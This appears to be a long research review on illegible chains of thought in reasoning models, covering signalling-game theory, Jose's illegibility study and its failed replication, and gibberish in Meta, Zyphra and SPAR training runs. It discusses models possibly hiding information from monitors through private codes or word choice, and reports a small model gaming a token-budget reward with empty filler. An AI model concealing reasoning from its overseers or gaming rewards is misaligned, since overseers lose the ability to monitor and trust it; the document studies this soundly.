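The results also don't show that the irrelevant traces had become a code. A trace that fails as a record of A\* could still carry information in some other form, especially after GRPO. One could test this by giving the model a maze with a trace it had written for a different one and seeing whether it still solved the maze. Valmeekam and colleagues say only that traces need not have a meaning people can interpret. They also argue that relying on traces to monitor models for safety is unwise. Their maze models support this only weakly, because a large language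 model starts out reasoning in human language, but the paper reports broadly similar results from fine-tuning the pretrained model Qwen3-8B.

### Two tokens and one bit

The shift from refreshing context to reasoning is harder to explain because different tokens must acquire different meanings. The simplest case has two tokens and two meanings to convey.

Suppose the model has worked out whether a number is even or odd, and a later step needs to know. Call this fact the hidden bit, and suppose that both values are equally likely. The model writes either *x* or *y*, neither of which means anything yet, and the later step must answer from that token alone. One possible convention is that *x* stands for even and *y* for odd. Let *p* be the probability that the token matches the bit under this convention, and *q* the probability that the later step reads the token according to it. The answer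 is correct if both steps follow the convention, and also if both break it, because the two errors cancel:

accuracy = *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) = 1/2 + 2(*p* − 1/2)(*q* − 1/2)

| *p* and *q* | Accuracy | Accuracy gained by raising *p* alone by 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.55 | 0.505 | 0.001 |
| 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.008 |

The last column comes from the slope of the formula. Accuracy rises with *p* at a rate of 2*q* − 1, and with *q* at a rate of 2*p* − 1, so the writer's and reader's incentives to follow the convention each depend entirely on how well the other follows it. When *p* and *q* are both 0.5, both incentives are zero. Even a writer that always matches the bit does no better than chance if the reader is guessing, since accuracy is still 0.5 when *p* is 1 and *q* is 0.5.

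Chance has to break this deadlock. If both sides happen to lean slightly the same way, each is rewarded a little for leaning further, which increases the other's reward for doing so, and the code grows stronger. Either direction works. With *p* and *q* both at 0.1, the model uses the tokens the other way round and again scores 0.82. *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (2025) notes that a game with two states has two equally good conventions because the signals start out arbitrary. This arbitrariness would also make such a code private, because an outsider couldn't look up which token means even, and another training run might settle on the opposite.

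Very small leans are easily lost in the noise of training. Suppose each group has eight rollouts, about half of them correct, as in the earlier filler-word example. When *q* is 0.55, writing the matching token raises the chance of success from 45% to 55%, and that benefit outweighs luck after about 16 groups. When *q* is 0.501, it takes about 40,000 groups, or roughly an eighth of R1-Zero's training run, and any particular hidden bit would matter in only some of them. A code is therefore much more likely to form if the tokens start with a larger lean, perhaps from loose associations the model picked up in pretraining.

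The model must also have no easier way to pass the bit on. In a transformer, a later step can often read the network's internal activity at an earlier token, so the bit gets through whichever token was written. The written token matters mainly in long calculations that must pass through the trace, so the pressure to form a code should be greatest there. *State over Tokens* (2025) describes reasoning tokens as carriers of state between separate cycles of computation, whatever they mean as English.

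### What is known about learning such codes

The philosopher David Lewis introduced games of this kind in 1969, and mathematicians have since studied how simple learners behave in them. *Reinforcement learning in signaling game* (Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès, 2011) describes the learning rule with urns. The sender has an urn for each state, containing one ball for each signal. The receiver has an urn for each signal, containing one ball for each possible answer. Both draw at random, and after a success each returns its ball and adds another of the same colour. With two signals, the first success raises the chance of repeating each of those choices from 1/2 to 2/3, which starts to break the symmetry between the options.

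Argiento and colleagues had already proved that these learners eventually arrive at a perfect code when there are two equally likely states, two signals and two answers. Hu and colleagues prove that communication still improves on average in larger games, but the learners can settle permanently on an imperfect code. For example, two states may share one signal while another state has two signals to itself. One such code in their paper reaches 80% of the best possible score.

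So reward alone can create a language, at least among very simple learners, but it does so less reliably with neural networks. *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) trained pairs of agents to find a treasure that one could locate easily but only the other could reach. Useful communication emerged more consistently when the agents had an added incentive to send informative signals or to respond to signals, but neither incentive made it fully reliable.

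*Learning a non-linguistic code for inferred rules from reward* (Capone, 2026) shows clearly how learning fails. One network, the speaker, sees a few examples of a rule that transforms a grid of coloured cells, such as rotating it. It then sends eight symbols from an alphabet of 32 initially meaningless ones. A second network, the executor, sees only those symbols and a new grid, and must apply the rule to that grid. The speaker learns from reward alone, much as a model trained on outcomes does. The executor has an easier task because it learns from the correct grids.

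When training included one-, two- and three-step rules from the start, the speaker came to send nearly the same message whatever it saw. The message then gave the executor no information, so the executor learned to ignore it, and the speaker gained nothing by varying it. This is the deadlock at *p* = *q* = 0.5, which the networks in Capone's experiments entered during training.

Capone found two ways to keep the speaker from settling on a constant message. The first was to start training with single-step rules. With a few dozen equally common rules to tell apart, a constant message does noticeably worse than an informative one, so the speaker never adopts it. The second was to add a term to the speaker's objective that favours messages that depend on what it sees. Accuracy on new three-step rules was 2.3% with mixed training, 15.8% when training started with single-step rules, and 15.0% with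 mixed training plus the extra term.

The deadlock never occurred with a second library of 17 operations, even with mixed training, and Capone could not find a property of the rules that predicted when it would occur. But in a small pilot with two copies of a pretrained language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, the code collapsed in all eight runs without the extra term, including the four that used the staged order. With the term, seven of eight saved models had an informative code, though they solved only 6% to 8% of new three-step rules.

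Ordinary outcome-based training doesn't reward a model for varying its gibberish according to what it has worked out, so by default the gibberish may well stay constant. A commenter under 1a3orn's post observed that nearly every block of dots in the GPT-5 traces METR published contained exactly 16 dots. This is weak evidence because METR had shortened some of the blocks. A block that never varies can't carry a message, though it could still give the model extra computation.

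Capone's results also suggest that a newcomer can learn at least part of a private code. A new executor, trained only on the messages of a speaker that had stopped learning, solved 11% to 12% of the new rules. When Capone shuffled the messages, the executor solved about 0.4%. With enough of a model's traces and a record of what each one led to, an outsider might be able to learn the model's code in a similar way.

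### Giving new tokens a meaning on purpose

In *Thinking Without Words*, Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2026) tried to create such a language in larger models. They added 64 new tokens with random internal representations to a model's vocabulary and made the model write up to 128 of them in place of a chain of thought. They wanted to make reasoning more efficient, since a short code takes less compute to generate than pages of English.

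Reinforcement learning alone didn't turn the new tokens into a very useful language, even though Qwen3-8B had to write in them instead of English until it began its answer. The model solved 82.4% of the problems on the MATH-500 benchmark before training and 82.0% after a million episodes with the new tokens, though its replies were about a tenth as long.

Ramji and colleagues made the new tokens useful through a warm-up before reinforcement learning. They first gave the model a problem, a readable chain of thought, a string of new tokens and the answer. They blocked the model from drawing directly on the readable reasoning when it produced the answer, so anything useful in that reasoning could reach the answer only through the new tokens. They then trained the model to write the tokens from the problem alone. After three rounds of this warm-up, followed by reinforcement learning, the model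 solved 90.8% of the problems. A version trained to reason in English solved 92.6% but used more than ten times as many tokens.

The tokens seem to have become more than interchangeable filler. In a separate test, shuffling their order lowered accuracy from 90.6% to 82.8%, roughly the untrained model's level. Their frequencies also came to resemble those of words in a human language, which fits 1a3orn's prediction. This is weaker evidence than the shuffling, because any process that makes common tokens more common can produce a skewed distribution even if the tokens mean nothing.

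In this experiment, meaningless tokens acquired a use because the researchers forced information from readable reasoning through them. The result shows that a language model can learn to work in a vocabulary nobody else understands. It is also some evidence against the idea that outcome rewards alone would teach a model to do this. However, the failed attempt gave the model tokens it had never seen, whereas o3's strange words were ordinary English words that already had many associations.

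### Whether plain words already do the job

The main objection to this account is that a model already has words for most of what it needs to remember. The model in the example of even and odd numbers could write "even" or "odd". If it writes and reads those words correctly 99% of the time, the formula gives an accuracy of 98%. Replacing them with *x* and *y* would at first cut accuracy to 50%, so reward would push the model back to English. Writing *x* or *y* beside the English word would do no harm, but the later step could already get the bit from the word, so learning the code would earn no extra reward.

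1a3orn made a similar objection in reply to a commenter who thought that models would hide information in their choice of synonyms. For example, a model choosing among eight words like "firm", "robust" and "sound" to describe a plan could convey three bits each time. 1a3orn answered that these words already differ in meaning. A plan can be reasonable without being robust, and a model would presumably use those distinctions before building an unrelated code on top of them. 1a3orn added that reinforcement learning seems mostly to amplify patterns a model already has, and that researchers find it hard to teach models to reason in hidden codes even when they try.

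The objection is strong wherever a short, accurate English expression exists. It is weaker where the model draws a distinction that English has no ready word for, where a length penalty outweighs the benefit of using the English expression, or where developers penalize the model for using the plain word. These conditions make a private code more likely, but they don't by themselves get two meaningless tokens out of the deadlock.

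A familiar word with roughly the right meaning can acquire a new use much more easily than gibberish can. When o3 first used "watchers" for whoever might be checking its work, the word's ordinary sense already put *p* and *q* well above 0.5, and each further stretch of its meaning could build on the last. A model could drift far from English this way without ever having to give meaning to gibberish. Under the signalling argument, semantic drift is therefore a more likely route to a private working language than the one the 2024 comment described.

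## October 2025 to mid-2026: measuring illegible reasoning, and a replication that failed

In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, Jose (2025) tried to measure how often models from several companies write gibberish and whether it helps them, which a signalling model can't show. He concluded that reinforcement learning probably makes some traces illegible and that models make some use of the illegible parts. In 2026 nostalgebraist repeated Jose's R1 experiment with a different hosting company, and the gibberish did not appear. Jose found this convincing and withdrew some of his claims.

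### Grading the traces of 14 models

Jose gave the 14 models questions from GPQA Diamond without the answer choices, which made the questions harder. Ten of the models were reasoning models: R1, R1-Zero, six versions of Claude, and Alibaba's QwQ and Qwen3 235B. The other four were DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and two models that had learned by imitating R1.

Another language model, GPT-4o, graded the traces in chunks of about 5,000 characters, giving higher scores to less legible text. Text that scores 3 contains some condensed phrases, and text that scores above 5 is hard to monitor. One of R1's traces on a chemistry problem starts in plain English. In a chunk that scored 5, "benz Sibelius" appears where "benzyne" belongs, but the sentence still makes sense. In a chunk that scored 8, R1 writes "Mom likes y'all base abstracts tot tern" shortly before it gives an answer.

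R1-Zero had an average score of 4.59, R1 4.30, QwQ 3.78, and the two imitators about 3.3. Every reasoning model except the Claude models sometimes wrote illegible traces, and all of them went back to legible text for the answer. DeepSeek-V3, the starting point for R1 and R1-Zero, almost never wrote illegible text, which Jose took as a sign that reinforcement learning was responsible. Model size explained little of the illegibility.

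The imitators' score is harder to interpret because it could mean that imitation passes on illegibility, or that the grader gives a 3 to reasoning that is merely untidy.

Traces usually started out very legible and got worse towards the end. Harder questions also produced more illegible traces, even after Jose divided the scores by trace length. The models wrote legibly again as soon as they began the answer, so he doubts that they were simply becoming incoherent in long texts. He suggests that a model's tendency to write clearly is strongest at the start, and that each additional token can move it further from the kind of text it was trained on.

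### Cutting a trace where it becomes illegible

Jose tested whether QwQ could manage without the illegible parts of its reasoning. He cut each trace where a chunk first scored 6 or more for illegibility and gave the model everything before the cut. He then made it answer immediately, because it would often write at least as much again if allowed to continue reasoning. Incorrect answers increased by 36%, and Jose concluded that the illegible text was useful to the model.

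A commenter objected that the cut also removes any sensible reasoning that comes later. In the commenter's example, a model is adding 43, 29, 86 and 12. After reaching 72, it starts repeating the word "marinade" in its trace, but it still writes the next two totals, 158 and 170, between the repetitions. Cutting the trace at the first "marinade" removes two of the three additions, so accuracy should fall even if the word does nothing.

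Jose repeated the test with chunks of 500 characters and got similar results. Smaller chunks protect legible text just before the gibberish starts, but the cut still removes legible text after it.

The test also puts the model in an unfamiliar situation, since it has to answer after a trace that stops partway through. The format affected the loan model described earlier when it had to answer without its trace. In one exploratory experiment, just asking a model to split its thoughts into separate blocks, without rewording them, lowered its accuracy on MATH by 7%.

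The 36% is weak evidence that gibberish helps, because it also includes the loss of later readable steps and the effect of an odd format. The test doesn't show how much of the figure is due to the gibberish itself.

Jose's other test on QwQ avoids these problems because it leaves the traces intact. He sampled 100 attempts at each question and checked whether legibility correlated with correctness. The correlation was positive on some questions and negative on others, and averaged only 0.061. Jose argues that if the model had found a code more powerful than English, its illegible attempts should have done better.

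This is reasonable evidence against a private language that works better than English. It doesn't rule out one that works about as well, because the correlation would also be near zero in that case, or if the gibberish did nothing.

### Whether a few tokens carry the training signal

Jose considered three explanations for the illegible text. He thought it was unlikely to be a complex code, because of the near-zero correlation and because Claude models perform very well with legible traces. He also doubted that it was a meaningless accident of unstable training, because cutting it had lowered accuracy. He preferred a version of vestigial reasoning, in which the tokens don't contain the reasoning but still help the model reason, for instance by priming the next step or giving it extra passes of computation.

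To explain why such text would become illegible, he cites a finding that some tokens matter far more than others in training. Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, studied reinforcement learning through the entropy of each token, which measures how undecided the model is about what to write next:

entropy = −Σ *p* log *p*

The sum runs over all the tokens that could come next. With natural logarithms, the entropy is 1.39 when a model gives four tokens a probability of 25% each, and 0.06 when it gives one token 99% and another 1%. Wang and colleagues found that only about 20% of the tokens in a trace have high entropy, and that these are forks where the reasoning could go in different directions. The remaining tokens mostly complete a thought whose direction is already set.

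Leaving the other 80% of tokens out of the update can improve performance. Wang and colleagues report that the gains from training on the forks alone grew with model size. Their 32-billion-parameter model scored 63.5 on AIME 2024 and 56.7 on AIME 2025, which they call a record for this kind of training on base models with fewer than 600 billion parameters.

Jose suggests that strong reinforcement learning might therefore mainly optimize the few words that move the reasoning forward, rather than the text around them. That would explain why illegible reasoning performs no better than English. He thinks this idea also weakly predicts more illegibility on hard questions, which need more steps and more of these connecting words.

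The study supports only part of this argument. Forks plausibly carry most of the training signal, because the update pushes hardest on tokens the model had given a low probability. But text that gets little signal should stay roughly as it was, in ordinary English, unless something else changes it. Gibberish also seems likely to get a strong signal. The model presumably gave "Sibelius" a very low probability in the middle of a chemical name, so if the word had appeared there during training, it would have received one of the largest pushes in the trace, up or down.

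If Jose is right, making traces legible shouldn't reduce performance much. He cites the Claude models as evidence, but notes that they gained less from using a chain of thought than other leading models did, so Anthropic may have given them less reinforcement learning. He also warns that training for legibility could teach a model to write traces that look good without changing how it thinks.

### Deleting the gibberish and retraining

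Commenters proposed a test that would give the model time to adjust:

1. Sample traces and answers from the model.
2. Delete the illegible words from the traces, or replace them with dots.
3. Fine-tune the model on the edited traces and the original answers.
4. Compare its accuracy with the original model's.

If accuracy falls after deletion, the dots would show whether the gibberish was serving only as filler.

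Caleb Biddulph, who suggested the version with dots, also disagreed with how Jose used his term "vestigial". He had meant tokens that don't help the trained model, except that it might get confused without them. Fine-tuning should remove that confusion.

A similar earlier study, Anthropic's *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?*, reports that training Claude 3.7 Sonnet on paraphrased versions of its traces did not reduce its performance. If the model had been hiding information in its choice of words, paraphrasing should have destroyed some of it. However, Claude's traces were already readable, so the result provides little evidence about gibberish.

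One commenter who had run a paraphrasing experiment gave a 90% probability that deletion and retraining would lower performance by no more than 3% for any of the models in Jose's paper. They guessed that careful deletion could bring the loss below 1%.

Jose expected a loss of more than 3%, though less than in his truncation test, for traces at least as illegible as o3's average. He thought useful words were hard to pick out. In one garbled passage, the phrase "leading possibly to three product calculation" gives away the right answer, three. When he asked a Claude model to explain the passage, it replied only that it was confused. A model told to delete nonsense might delete the "three" as well.

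The two predictions could both be right. The commenter's prediction covers the models Jose tested, which didn't include o3. Jose says R1 and QwQ write fairly legible traces about half the time, so he was predicting a larger loss for less legible traces. A loss of around 3% would also be hard to interpret, since Jose mentions earlier work in which training on paraphrased traces caused a 3–4% loss by itself.

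Jose wanted to try something similar but never got around to it, and nobody seems to have published a result since. The experiment would be fairly cheap to run on an open model, provided the model writes gibberish.

### The same experiment with another host

DeepSeek published R1's weights, so anyone with enough hardware can run it, but many researchers use OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to companies that host open models. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, nostalgebraist (2026) describes using R1 this way and usually getting long but fluent traces, even on GPQA. Some hosts, however, intermittently returned "token soup", a jumble of unrelated words and fragments that resembled the R1 examples in Jose's paper.

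When nostalgebraist first raised this, Jose recalled that the hosts with legible traces were those OpenRouter marked as serving a quantized R1, which stores the model's numbers less precisely to save memory. That would have meant that the more faithful copies produced the gibberish. But the records of the R1 run behind the paper show that every request went to one company, Targon, apparently for a version quantized to 8 bits.

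nostalgebraist reran the experiment using Jose's code. By then only two companies offered R1 through OpenRouter. Azure's copy frequently returned no final answer, apparently because it ran out of room while reasoning, so nostalgebraist used Novita, which also serves an 8-bit version. As in the original, R1 attempted 100 questions three times each and GPT-4o graded the traces:

| | Targon (original) | Novita (rerun) |
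|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility | 4.31 | 2.28 |
| Traces scoring 3 or more | 79.3% | 33% |
| Traces scoring 5 or more | 34.9% | 0.5% |
| Traces scoring 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Partially correct answers | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

No trace from Novita scored above 5. (The paper gives 29.4% as the share of R1 traces with the worst scores, and nostalgebraist couldn't reproduce that figure from the stored data. Either figure is far above zero.)

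Novita's copy of R1 also answered more accurately than Targon's, especially where Targon's had written gibberish. On questions where Targon's traces had an average score of 7 or more, Targon's answers were wrong 78% of the time and Novita's 48%. A damaged copy is unlikely to outperform an intact one, so this suggests that Novita's copy was not a faulty one that had lost R1's natural way of thinking, a possibility that the legibility scores alone leave open.

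nostalgebraist did not find out what was wrong at Targon. A comparison with DeepSeek's own service would have been the best check, but DeepSeek no longer offers R1 there.

### How a faulty server produces random words

At each step, the network gives a logit to every token in its vocabulary, and R1's vocabulary has more than 100,000 tokens. A token's probability is proportional to *e* raised to the power of its logit. Suppose the sensible next token has a logit 20 higher than each of 100,000 others. The chance of picking one of the others is then about 1 in 5,000. If a fault halves the gap to 10, the chance of picking the sensible token drops to 18%, and the program usually picks one of the others more or less at random.

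Setting the temperature to 2 instead of 1 would halve the gap in exactly this way. Coarse rounding or an error in the software that runs the network could also blur the logits. Jose had noticed that a low temperature produced fewer illegible traces. This fits this account, but it would also be expected if the model had learned the gibberish in training but gave it low probability.

Milder faults can also do a lot of damage, because the model reads each stray token when generating the rest of the trace. Suppose a fault derails the model once every 10,000 tokens on average. A trace of 1,000 tokens then has about a 10% chance of going wrong, and a trace of 10,000 tokens has a 63% chance. So gibberish would be more common late in traces and on hard questions that need long traces, which is the pattern Jose found. His adjustment for length might not remove the effect, since one derailment can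 spoil everything after it.

The clean final answers fit this explanation less well. In Jose's data, the models always returned to legible text after the trace, whereas nostalgebraist had seen gibberish in answers too. Perhaps the fault has fewer chances to appear in a short answer, or switching from reasoning to answering helps the model recover.

If the server was adding the random words, R1 may never have written them during training, in which case reward couldn't have reinforced them. The R1 scores would then not be evidence for or against the gibberish hypothesis. The comparison with DeepSeek-V3 is also much weaker, because V3 might have had a better host. This problem doesn't affect DeepSeek's own description of R1-Zero's messy traces.

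### What Jose conceded and what he still defends

In his reply to nostalgebraist, Jose agreed that bad hosting had contaminated his results and that the paper lacked good evidence for some of its conclusions. He said he should have compared how well R1 performed with different hosts instead of relying on OpenRouter's labels. In hindsight he thought he should have written a blog post about some of the results instead of a paper, and he apologised for not doing so.

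He still finds some of the results interesting, particularly those suggesting that models get some use out of illegible reasoning. He thinks the results from the Qwen models depend less on the host, but he isn't confident. nostalgebraist had earlier said that they didn't know QwQ well enough to judge whether it had a similar problem. The QwQ results are unconfirmed, and an obvious next step is to repeat them with several hosts.

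Jose also disputed nostalgebraist's inference from the rerun that the gibberish wasn't helping R1 reach the right answer. Jose argued that illegible reasoning could help a model even if legible reasoning would have helped more, and that it could still be dangerous if the model can use the text better than people can monitor it. nostalgebraist agreed, and explained that the claim was only that R1 would have done better with legible traces. nostalgebraist suspects that R1 would have done about as well by stopping when the gibberish began, but hasn't tested this.

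### Trouble with the grader

*What counts as illegible reasoning?*, a LessWrong post from April 2026, describes another failed attempt to reproduce illegible reasoning in open models. Its author wanted to extend Jose's work by testing whether illegible passages affect the answer, but had difficulty getting R1 to produce illegible traces.

The author also found that different grading models gave inconsistent scores, and that a grader might be reacting to Chinese words even when they made sense in context. Other readers told Jose that his grader gave high illegibility scores to some reasoning that was legible but hard to follow. In the rerun, for example, the grader gave three Novita traces a 5, mostly citing chemical notation, convoluted names and repetition, but a chemist might have no trouble reading those traces.

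These problems affect small differences more than large ones. A grader that dislikes chemical notation could raise an average from 2 to 3, but "Mom likes y'all base abstracts" is clearly not chemical notation. The April post describes the scores as useful for a first filter, but possibly too imprecise to settle whether a model depends on illegible text.

Emmons and colleagues were more careful, checking that their grader's scores responded properly to traces they had deliberately degraded. They also measured coverage, meaning whether a trace contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same output. A trace in a private language should fail on both legibility and coverage, while a trace that merely contains some junk could lose points only for legibility.

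The April post reports one further test on QwQ that avoided cutting traces short. The test gave the model a complete trace, had it answer several times, and compared its accuracy with its usual accuracy on the same question. Traces that GPT-4o had graded as more illegible led to more correct answers. This suggested that the gibberish helped, but the effect disappeared when the analysis controlled for the length of the reasoning.

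## Late 2025 to 2026: training runs that produced gibberish

Jose's R1 traces came from a finished model on another company's servers, which made it hard to tell whether training had produced the gibberish. People who run the training themselves can watch gibberish appear. Meta and a smaller company, Zyphra, both reported that stray tokens can spread when they appear in successful rollouts. A research project on small models deliberately produced a lot of nonsense, and its models seem to have learned to ignore it. None of these runs showed gibberish becoming useful to the model.

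### Meta's coding model

Meta's finding is a short passage in *CWM* (2025), its report on a 32-billion-parameter coding model called Code World Model. Meta trained the model with a variant of GRPO on mathematics, competitive programming and software engineering. Gibberish usually lowers the reward, so it becomes rarer at the start of reinforcement learning. According to Meta, it can increase again later "when some successful gibberish trajectories get reinforced", especially in the software engineering tasks. (A trajectory is a rollout, including any use of tools.)

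In those tasks, the model had to fix a problem in a real codebase. It could run commands, edit files and read the results for up to 128 turns and about 131,000 tokens. Each rollout received a single reward at the end for everything the model had written: 1 if the fix passed a set of hidden tests, 0 if it failed but closely resembled the reference solution, and −1 otherwise.

Stray tokens are hard to avoid in such long rollouts. Even if the model wrote an average of only one stray token per 100,000 tokens, most of these rollouts would contain at least one, including many of the successful ones.

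That doesn't explain why gibberish increased, since failed rollouts would contain it too, and training on average neither reinforces nor discourages a useless token. Dividing by length could favour filler in failing rollouts, but Meta had removed that step from GRPO because it encourages long failing rollouts. Three other explanations remain possible. Meta used no KL penalty, so nothing pulled the model back towards ordinary text. Training was also not strictly on-policy, because it used rollouts from versions of the model up to 100 training steps old. The model may also have become better at recovering from stray tokens, which would weaken the early pressure against them.

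Meta's countermeasure was to discard any rollout containing a token that was both rare and improbable. The tokenizer numbers its tokens roughly from common to rare, and Meta counted those above 100,000, out of 128,256, as rare. A token was improbable if:

log probability < −log(128,256) − 2

This is a probability below about one in 950,000. Picking at random from the whole vocabulary would give each token a one in 128,256 chance, so the rule catches tokens to which the model assigned less than a seventh of that probability.

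Meta reports that the rule stopped any increase in gibberish, which is fairly good evidence that reinforcement was the cause. If gibberish had spread as a side effect of updates from other rollouts, discarding the rollouts that contained it should have made less difference. However, Meta gives no gibberish rates and describes no comparison run, so the size of the effect is unknown.

The rule also misses nonsense tokens that training has already made likely, because it catches only improbable ones. To prevent a habit of using them, it has to be applied before they become likely. It would probably miss o3's loops too, since they consist mostly of ordinary English words.

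### How stray tokens get into rollouts

Zyphra reported a similar problem in the *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026). The report defines gibberish as a brief burst of seemingly random tokens from which the model recovers. In one example, a rare Chinese character appears while the model is counting brackets in a formula. In another, the stray token is an unused vocabulary slot that stands for no text. The reasoning then mostly continues as before. Zyphra still doesn't consider the gibberish harmless, because it found that gibberish was likely to reinforce itself through successful traces. The report doesn't support this finding with counts from different points in training.

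Zyphra does provide good evidence about where the tokens come from. It stopped the model at each one and looked at the probabilities of the alternatives. The most likely token was a sensible continuation, most often "the". The top three tokens typically had about 70% of the probability, but much of the rest was spread thinly over the vocabulary. Zyphra concludes that the model had no particular preference for the stray token, and that the sampling program sometimes picked an improbable token because there were so many of them. A faulty server can produce random words in much the same way, but these appeared while Zyphra was generating text from its own model, and training can reward such tokens.

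Zyphra recommends min-p sampling, which excludes any token whose probability is below a small fraction of the most likely token's. In its most degraded test checkpoint, a min-p threshold of 0.00001 reduced the share of responses containing flagged gibberish from 19.9% to 0.1%. This drop was close to guaranteed, because Zyphra's rule for flagging gibberish, like Meta's, counts only extremely improbable tokens, and min-p excludes nearly all of those. Min-p would not remove nonsense that training had already made likely.

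Meta used the rule to discard rollouts, but Zyphra found it neither precise nor sensitive enough to decide which rollouts should count in training. Zyphra instead monitors the share of rare tokens, which often rises before other signs of trouble. It also cancels the reward for any rollout with a highly repetitive passage, even if the answer is right. That check might catch loops like o3's, but not random characters.

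### Nonsense at high temperature

In late 2025 a team in SPAR, a mentorship programme for AI safety research, tried to train models whose reasoning was illegible but useful, whereas Meta and Zyphra had been trying to get rid of gibberish. The team's post, *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility*, describes experiments on two Qwen models, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, that had learned to reason by imitating R1.

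The team trained these models using GRPO, usually with five rollouts for each of 128 questions per update. To save computing power, they trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole network. The questions came from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and Big-Math, a larger collection that also includes olympiad problems.

Raising the sampling temperature worked best. In the earlier example with 100,000 unlikely alternatives to a sensible token, a temperature of 1.5 increases the chance of picking an unlikely token from about 1 in 5,000 to about 1 in 7. In some runs the team also added an entropy bonus to the reward, equal to 0.005 times the entropy summed over the response. A 300-token response with an average entropy of 0.5 per token gets a bonus of 0.75, which is large if a right answer is worth 1.

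With both settings, several runs on GSM8K produced more and more strange tokens while accuracy rose or stayed the same. The team saw little or no nonsense with a temperature of 1.3 or without the bonus. These runs are weak evidence that nonsense spreads by accident, because part of the reward directly favoured unpredictable text.

A longer run on Big-Math is more informative. The team trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model on about 64,000 problems at temperature 1.5 without an entropy bonus. It eventually wrote some nonsense even when they sampled from it at temperature 1, so the habit outlasted the setting that had produced it. In a problem about walnut trees, for example, it wrote:

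> FFFFFF need to find the total number of walnut trees after planting.

The nonsense replaces "I", but a reader can still follow the sentence. A few lines later the model writes "cents = 4 + 6 = 10" and gives the right answer.

The team doesn't know why this run didn't need the bonus. It may have been long enough without it, as it used about twice as many problems as the GSM8K run that the post quotes from. The comparison with a control model trained at temperature 1 is also not clear-cut, because the control's traces were less readable on problems the models got wrong. The team suggests that the model trained at high temperature first learned to make sharper predictions to offset the temperature, and only later began to tolerate nonsense.

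Some of the same tokens appeared in several runs with different random seeds, including "Schedulers", "Illuminate", "-ves" and a Chinese phrase for "does not mean". If the gibberish were purely a matter of luck, the tokens should have differed between runs. The overlap suggests that something in the shared starting model made these tokens easier to adopt. The team proposes checking how likely the original model was to write them.

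### Whether the models used it

The team concludes that the models learned to ignore the nonsense. Nearly all the example traces contained the whole calculation in readable English, with gibberish between the steps. The strange tokens sometimes replaced a name or the opening words of a step, but never seemed to replace anything the answer depended on. The team adds that tokens completely unrelated to the problem, such as scraps of JavaScript, may be easier to ignore than odd English words, because they have less influence on what the model writes next.

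This is a reasonable reading of the traces, but the team didn't test it by deleting the tokens. In a footnote, they call the delete-and-retrain comparison more rigorous and leave it for later. The readable steps show that the model didn't need a code on these problems, but the gibberish could still have helped slightly, for instance by giving the model extra computation.

The conditions also differed from those in which a private language might be expected to form. The GSM8K run had 234 updates and about 150,000 rollouts, roughly 3% as many rollouts as R1-Zero's training. The models were small and the problems mostly easy, so plain English was enough to solve them. High temperature also garbled the final answers as well as the traces. The experiments show that a model can learn to produce nonsense habitually without losing accuracy, but they provide little evidence about what a large model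 would do with that habit over a much longer run.

### Rewarding distance from ordinary text

In some runs the SPAR team reversed the sign of the KL penalty, which rewarded the model for moving away from its reference copy. They tried coefficients from −0.001 to −0.1.

The models often kept their readable reasoning and added junk after it. In one example, the model correctly works out that a week's activities take eight hours, repeats itself several times, and then writes an exclamation mark and a dollar sign over and over for hundreds of tokens. The team suggests that adding junk is the easiest way to diverge, because it doesn't interfere with the reasoning that earns the reward for a right answer.

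The junk is more clearly useless here than in the high-temperature runs because the model produced it after finishing the calculation, when it could no longer help. Training had rewarded strangeness directly, but the model still reasoned in English.

This also depended on temperature. With a coefficient of −0.05 and a temperature of 0.3, traces often stayed fully readable after two passes through GSM8K. At a low temperature the model rarely samples an odd token, so training has few odd rollouts to reward, and the reward for strange text apparently has little effect.

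When the team asked the models to explain their repeated tokens, the models restated the problem or the answer. The team sees this as a sign that the tokens aren't part of a code. This is weak evidence, because models this small might be unable to describe a code even if they used one.

### Token budgets

The team also tested whether pressure for brevity would lead the 7-billion-parameter model to compress its reasoning. The prompt stated a budget, and the reward was:

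reward = (1 if correct, otherwise 0) − 0.002 × |budget − tokens used|

Missing the budget by 500 tokens therefore cancelled out a right answer.

In a short run, the team mixed budgets of 10 and 500 tokens. The model learned to distinguish between them, but still used about 270 tokens when its budget was 10, which reduced its reward by 0.52. Its accuracy was 86.5% with the small budget and 88.8% with the large one. When it had tokens left over, it sometimes padded its response by inventing a second problem.

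A longer run used a budget of 50 tokens for every problem. By the end, the model had mostly stopped calculating and wrote almost exactly 50 tokens of empty statements. Asked how far ahead one runner finished in a 200-metre race, it wrote "The result is 14 meters" twice. (The right answer is 56.)

The team then softened the penalty by ignoring misses of up to 50 tokens, and lowered the budget gradually. Responses shrank to about 180 tokens, but accuracy fell from a peak of 80% to 47%. The reasoning was generally legible, though not always coherent. The model often wrote a plan in its trace and did the calculation in its answer, where a reader could still see it.

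None of these runs produced a compressed code. The team finds this somewhat reassuring, since developers of leading models now often train with token budgets. But a 7-billion-parameter model may be unable to invent a dense code. These models saved tokens by skipping work, and a more capable model might find other ways to save them.

### A minimum length

A commenter under the post described gibberish that appeared when a model had to write more. They were training Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, to forecast the outcomes of prediction-market questions. The traces kept getting shorter, and the commenter thought this was because the task was too hard for reasoning to help. To stop the shortening, they penalized traces under 800 or over 1,200 tokens.

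The traces then filled with strange language. The commenter had deleted the logs but still had one example, about whether Nintendo would announce a new console before a rival's release date. It starts sensibly and deteriorates into sentences like "Would not wish for no data, but a logical space open around company strain". These are ordinary English words in an order that makes little sense, unlike the stray characters in the SPAR traces.

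The commenter recalled that the traces looked normal with a window of 600 tokens plus or minus 400, but became complete gibberish with a window of around 1,600 tokens, the traces' average length before training. Higher temperatures produced more gibberish, and sooner.

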